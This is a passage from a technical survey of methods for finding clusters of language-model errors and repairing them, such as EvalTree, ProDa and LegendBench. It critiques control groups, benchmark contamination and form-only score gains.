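4. Compare the accuracy of the model under investigation on the "yes" texts with its accuracy on the whole dataset.

The comparison uses Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the description were unrelated to accuracy. A keyword search would be simpler, but a search for "Muslim" would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia.

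The researchers tried this on 26 groups for which they already had labels. With the correct labels, accuracy was significantly low in seven groups. SemSlicer found all seven and wrongly flagged one other, even though its labelling was far from perfect. Because there were 26 tests at the 5 per cent level, about one of the seven could be a chance result.

Reading the matching texts can also show that the description is wrong. One researcher who tried SemSlicer searched for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher had wanted texts about power imbalances, and searching for those worked much better.

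### Can anyone use the result?

Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching to users. Coverage is the group's share of all the model's errors, and the error ratio is the group's wrong answers divided by its right ones. The percentage cluster covers 36 of the 420 confident errors, or about 9 per cent, and has an error ratio of 36/44, or 0.82.

They wanted to explain a disappointing result from 2023, when Mozannar and colleagues taught people about GPT-3.5 Turbo's weaknesses and found that those people answered MMLU questions no better with its help. Two health subjects had error ratios of at least 0.5 and together covered 36.7 per cent of the errors on health questions, which is evidence against one possible reason, that the model's errors followed no pattern. Every mathematics subject reached the same threshold, so the lesson for users was simply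 that the model was bad at mathematics.

Poor automated descriptions were another possible reason. Stringham and colleagues scored descriptions against the known weaknesses and judged that a description scoring 4 out of 5 was generally detailed enough, while one scoring 3 often left out something important. The clustering method from the 2023 experiment never scored above 3.25. Mapper's results were uneven. It scored high on MMLU mathematics, but every subject there counted as a weakness, so it could score well just by naming the subjects.

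They also suspected that the 2023 experiment had measured the wrong thing. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 MMLU questions. The participants then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without studying the descriptions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

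The teaching also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13 to 87 per cent on questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 per cent on moral scenarios and from 50 to 8 per cent on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to the wrong questions. The 2023 experiment may have found no benefit because it scored final answers, and a person who correctly expects the model to fail may still be unable to answer the question alone.

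## Whether repair aimed at a cluster works

A developer who has confirmed a cluster can try to remove it instead of warning users about it. Targeted repair aims to fix one group of errors by changing the model, its training data or the way it generates text. Reconfidencing corrects the model's confidence but leaves its wrong answers unchanged, and Audit-Prune changes the test.

### The comparison that matters

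Almost any extra training on relevant material makes a model a little better, so a higher score after a repair doesn't show that finding the cluster helped. To show that, the developer needs a second copy of the model that gets the same amount of training on examples chosen without knowledge of the cluster. Both copies should then answer fresh questions from the cluster and questions of every other kind. These are invented results for the percentage cluster:

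| | Fresh questions from the cluster | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 93% |
| After 1,000 unguided examples | 70% | 94% |
| After 1,000 aimed examples | 85% | 93% |

Training aimed at the cluster raises accuracy there by 30 points, but any training would have raised it by 15. The overall score can hide the extra 15 points. The cluster makes up 80 of 6,000 answers, so those points add only 0.2 to the overall score, while being one point less accurate on the other answers lowers it by almost a full point. The model with aimed training would score about 0.8 points lower overall than one with other training, even though the repair worked.

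The questions have to be new. The developer chose the original 36 because the model answered them wrong, so random changes to that set can only raise the score, as in Williamson and colleagues' rewording experiment.

### Training on the weak branches of a tree

EvalTree, a system that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EVALTREE*, describe, finds weak abilities and generates training data for them. It first arranges a benchmark's questions in a tree:

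1. A language model describes the ability that each question requires, leaving out the question's details.
2. A second model turns the descriptions into embeddings.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into groups, then divides each group again, down to single questions.
4. A language model summarises each branch, starting from the single questions and working up.

A statistical test then checks whether the model's accuracy on a branch is significantly below a threshold, such as 40 per cent. A branch counts as weak only if accuracy on its larger sub-branches is also significantly below the threshold. If a model does badly on algebra as a whole but well on basic operations, the search moves down the tree to find the part of algebra it does badly on. EvalTree does not correct for running so many tests, but when Zeng and colleagues placed unused questions on the tree, accuracy in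 the weak branches was generally below the threshold again. Chance therefore doesn't explain most of the weaknesses.

Zeng and colleagues found nine weak branches in Llama 3.1 8B's results on 4,000 questions from MATH. GPT-4o mini then wrote 128 new problems with solutions, each aimed at one of these branches. After training on them, the model's accuracy on 1,000 other MATH questions rose from 48.7 to 52.4 per cent, averaged over five training runs. They report that this gain was 2.5 times the gain from training on 128 general mathematics problems, which implies about 37 more right answers rather than 15. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, aimed examples raised a DeepSeek coding model's accuracy from 29.2 to 36.9 per cent. Aimed data did slightly better than training examples taken directly from the benchmark.

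These scores cover the whole test set, so they show that the guidance was useful, but not that the model improved most on the weak branches. When the tree was built with a different clustering algorithm, the gain on MATH was about the same, but the gain on DS-1000 fell from 7.7 to 4.2 points.

The comparison also used equal amounts of training data but unequal numbers of language model calls. Describing the 4,000 questions took 4,000 calls, while writing and solving 128 problems took 256. With 4,000 calls, a developer could have produced about 2,000 general problems, and the experiment didn't test how well those would have worked. However, the tree doesn't depend on the model under test, so a developer can build it once and use it for many models.

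Some weaknesses should not be repaired. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, on a branch about sensitive communication. An automatic filter flagged 19.5 per cent of the requests in that branch as toxic, compared with 4.7 per cent overall. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters chose it 87 per cent of the time. Training GPT-4 to win more of these votes would have taught it to comply with toxic requests.

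### Aimed and random data for reading charts

*LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison above. It tests whether models can use a chart's legend, and separates reading the legend from binding (matching a legend entry to the right line or bar) and from extracting a value and reasoning about it. Qwen3-8B read 75.5 per cent of legends correctly, but its accuracy was 52.9 per cent on binding and 43.6 per cent on extracting values.

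They trained one copy of the model on random LegendBench examples and another on examples chosen mainly to target those two weaknesses. Both copies had the same training budget. ChartQA, in the last row, is a separate benchmark of real charts.

| | Before | Random examples | Aimed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the legend | 75.5% | 80.3% | 83.6% |
| Binding (targeted) | 52.9% | 61.5% | 69.0% |
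| Extracting values (targeted) | 43.6% | 49.0% | 50.7% |
| Reasoning | 47.1% | 55.1% | 52.1% |
| All LegendBench questions | 58.0% | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| ChartQA | 83.8% | 82.7% | 84.3% |

Targeting the examples helped binding a good deal but value extraction very little. Binding improved by 16.1 points with targeted examples and by 8.6 with random ones. Value extraction improved by 5.4 points with random examples, and targeting added only 1.7. The model copy given targeted examples also scored 3 points lower on reasoning than the copy given random ones.

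ChartQA is a better test of whether the skill carries over than LegendBench, whose test questions came from the same generator as the training examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skill does carry over, but the aimed copy gained only half a point on ChartQA, and confirming that gain would require repeated training runs.

### Loops from test failures to training data

Two systems from 2026 turn this kind of repair into a routine. *Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces ProDa, which starts from textbooks in 16 subjects and extracts concepts, facts that connect them, and chains of reasoning that use several facts. ProDa trains a model on 160,000 examples about the concepts and facts, then tests it on ProDa-16, a benchmark of questions about the chains. For each error, a language model decides whether the tested model lacked some knowledge or failed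 to combine what it knew, and ProDa generates 20 new examples aimed at that problem.

A model that trains only on its mistakes may lose abilities it already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. ProDa therefore fills the rest of the second training set with examples from the first about facts that the repair examples don't cover. The total stays at 160,000 examples, divided among subjects in proportion to the model's errors in each.

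All nine models improved in the second round, by 0.8 to 32.7 points, with a median of 3.7. To check for forgetting, Pan and colleagues used parts of MMLU and of C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. On each benchmark, eight of the nine models ended at or above their original scores. On C-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.6 to 49.5 per cent in the first round and recovered only to 50.2 per cent in the second, so the paper's claim that general capabilities "remain fully preserved" is too strong. Both checks used subjects close to the training material, where forgetting is perhaps less likely than in unrelated tasks.

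ProDa-16's average hides another side effect, a drop of 1 to 7 points in astronomy scores in all four Qwen3 models. The rule for dividing the training data is a likely cause. Astronomy has only 200 test questions, compared with 1,000 in most subjects, so it produces few errors however badly a model does. The rule would therefore cut astronomy's share of the training data for Qwen2.5-7B from 10,000 examples to about 2,500.

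The larger problem is that Pan and colleagues wrote the repair examples from failed ProDa-16 questions and then scored the models on ProDa-16 again. For gaps in knowledge, they even requested examples that explain why the model's answer was wrong and the listed answer right. The second score therefore partly measures how well the models learned corrections to known mistakes. New questions from the same reasoning chains would be a fairer test.

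Pan and colleagues compared ProDa with other ways of generating data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.7 per cent after a ProDa repair with 1,000 examples per subject, while no other method scored above 68.1 per cent with any amount of data. But the other methods were not given the model's failures on the test. A closer control would be to have ProDa write the same number of examples, in the same formats, about randomly chosen facts.

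The June system, described in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026), groups test questions by the information they provide, the task, the operations needed to solve them and the form of the answer. In one model's mathematics results, the error rate was 51 per cent on questions that involved arithmetic and 76 per cent on those that required keeping track of several constraints. Li, Yuan and Xu then selected synthetic training examples that used the combinations of operations on which the model was weakest, limiting repeats so that a few examples could not dominate.

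The model was tested on the AIME, a competition with whole-number answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right. The number solved rose from 2 to 8 of 30 on the 2025 exams and from 0 to 8 on the 2026 exams, and Li and colleagues report that general performance was essentially unchanged. These gains are relative to the starting model, so they include any improvement that the same amount of unguided data would have produced.

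With 128 attempts at each problem, a model can also get some right by luck. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses have a 1 − 0.999¹²⁸, or 12 per cent, chance of including the right one. On a set of 30 problems, that would average between three and four correct. A model that learned only to finish with a plausible whole number could therefore gain a few problems, though probably not eight on both sets.

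### Repair without retraining

A developer can also block a model's bad outputs without changing the model. PALLA, the filtering system in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, groups invalid outputs by cause, learns a small filter for each cause and rejects any output that matches one. It caught about half of a Qwen model's errors in MLIR and raised the compilation rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B's TypeScript programs by more than 60 per cent.

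These tests define an error as code that fails to compile, regardless of the model's confidence. That makes the filters easy to check, but a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. The method also needs errors with a recognisable form, such as a call to an operation that doesn't exist. A filter can't recognise a wrong date in a well-formed sentence.

Changing a model's internal activations can correct some errors of that second kind. Simhi and colleagues corrected a minority of errors this way on questions whose answers the model knew. Whether such a change is worth making depends on how many right answers it spoils. Suppose a model gets 960 of 1,000 questions right. A change that corrects 20 per cent of its 40 errors fixes 8 answers, but if it also spoils 1 per cent of the right answers, the model loses nearly 10.

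Adding information to the prompt can work better when the model has trouble recalling or combining facts, as it did on Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists. For the percentage cluster, the prompt might include the sentence "Each percentage applies to the current price." The system would have to recognise such questions before answering them, and the sentence would do harm if added to a question where both percentages refer to the original price.

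### When a repair changes only the form

A repair can raise a score by teaching a model how right answers look. Li and colleagues provide an unusually clear case of a score that changed for reasons of form. After further training, their model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 47.3 to 25.1 per cent, which looked like a loss of reasoning ability. In fact, the model was often giving the right answer and then carrying on with unrelated text, which the scoring program rejected. The training had never rewarded the model for predicting the marker that ends a document. The team corrected this, left the data unchanged and trained again:

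| | Before further training | After it | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH score | 47.3% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Responses that begin with the right answer | 50.4% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
| Share of those that the scorer accepted | 99.8% | 37.3% | 99.7% |

The last two rows cover the 5,545 questions, out of 6,511, that have a fixed set of possible answers. On these, the correction made the model stop on time but didn't make it correct more often. The higher score was deserved, because the scorer had been rejecting correct answers. But a team that responded to the drop by training on short, neatly finished logic puzzles might have seen a similar recovery and attributed it to better reasoning.

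Part of ProDa's improvement probably has the same source. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain, from 30.4 to 63.0 per cent, and Pan and colleagues attribute its low first score to its inability to follow the test's format. The test accepts only option letters, usually more than one, and gives no credit for a partly correct selection. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 4,804 errors, all but 17 were on questions with several right options. Such questions made up 7 per cent of the first training set but about 30 per cent of the repair examples, so the models also got much more practice at the format. In both of the sample errors that the paper prints for Qwen2.5-7B, the model selected all four options when only three were right. Learning to select fewer options would fix both errors, even if the model learned no physics or engineering.

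One LegendBench test could expose this kind of shortcut. It asks for a series' rank in the chart, then reorders the legend without changing the chart. Qwen3.5-27B scored 58 per cent when the legend order matched the ranking and 30 per cent when it didn't, so it was partly reading the answer off the legend. Zhang and colleagues' table of results after repair omits both this test and the one that checks whether a model declines to answer when the legend is hidden. The second omission matters for confident errors because none of the four specialised chart models they tested ever declined correctly, so training a model on charts may make it more willing to guess.

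### A design that would catch it

Suppose every repair example for the percentage cluster involves an equal rise and cut, with an answer such as "4 per cent lower, because the cut applies to the raised price". A model could learn to answer "lower, because" whenever it sees two percentages, and would do well on new questions of the same type. But a price that rises by 25 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent ends where it started, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The repaired model would get this question wrong, while the original model got it right for a bad reason.

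An experiment with four copies of the model could separate these possibilities. The first copy gets no further training, the second trains on unguided examples, and the third trains on examples aimed at the cluster. The fourth trains on examples with the same layout, length and tone as the aimed ones, but about other topics. If the fourth copy improves as much as the third, the repair taught form rather than content.

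The test questions also need controls for style. For each question, a writer would produce right and wrong answers that match in length, hedging and use of reasons. On the coat question, the right answer above could be paired with "4 per cent higher, because the rise applies to the lowered price". A surface-feature audit should then give an AUC close to 0.5. Each copy would answer three sets of new questions, one with ordinary options, one with style-matched options, and one with figures changed so that a different answer is right.

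| Where the aimed copy beats the other three | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only with ordinary options | It learned what right answers look like |
| With ordinary and style-matched options, but not with changed figures | It learned a stock answer |
| On all three sets | It learned to solve the problem |

The sets would have to be fairly large. With 100 questions each, the standard error of the difference between 70 and 85 per cent is about 6 points, treating the two results as independent. Distinguishing a 5-point difference from sampling noise would take more than 500 questions per set.

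The experiment should also measure confidence before and after the repair, because a repair can reduce errors while making the remaining ones harder to detect from the model's confidence. Before the repair, the model got 36 of 80 percentage questions wrong at an average confidence of 95 per cent, which implies only 4 errors. If the repaired model made 12 errors on 80 fresh questions at an average confidence of 99 per cent, the expected number would be 0.8. The excess would have fallen from 32 errors to about 11, but the ratio of actual to expected errors would have risen from 9 to 15.

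The count should include every fresh question, whatever the model's confidence. If it covered only answers given with more than 90 per cent confidence, a repair that lowered the model's confidence to 85 per cent but corrected no answers would appear to have removed the whole cluster.
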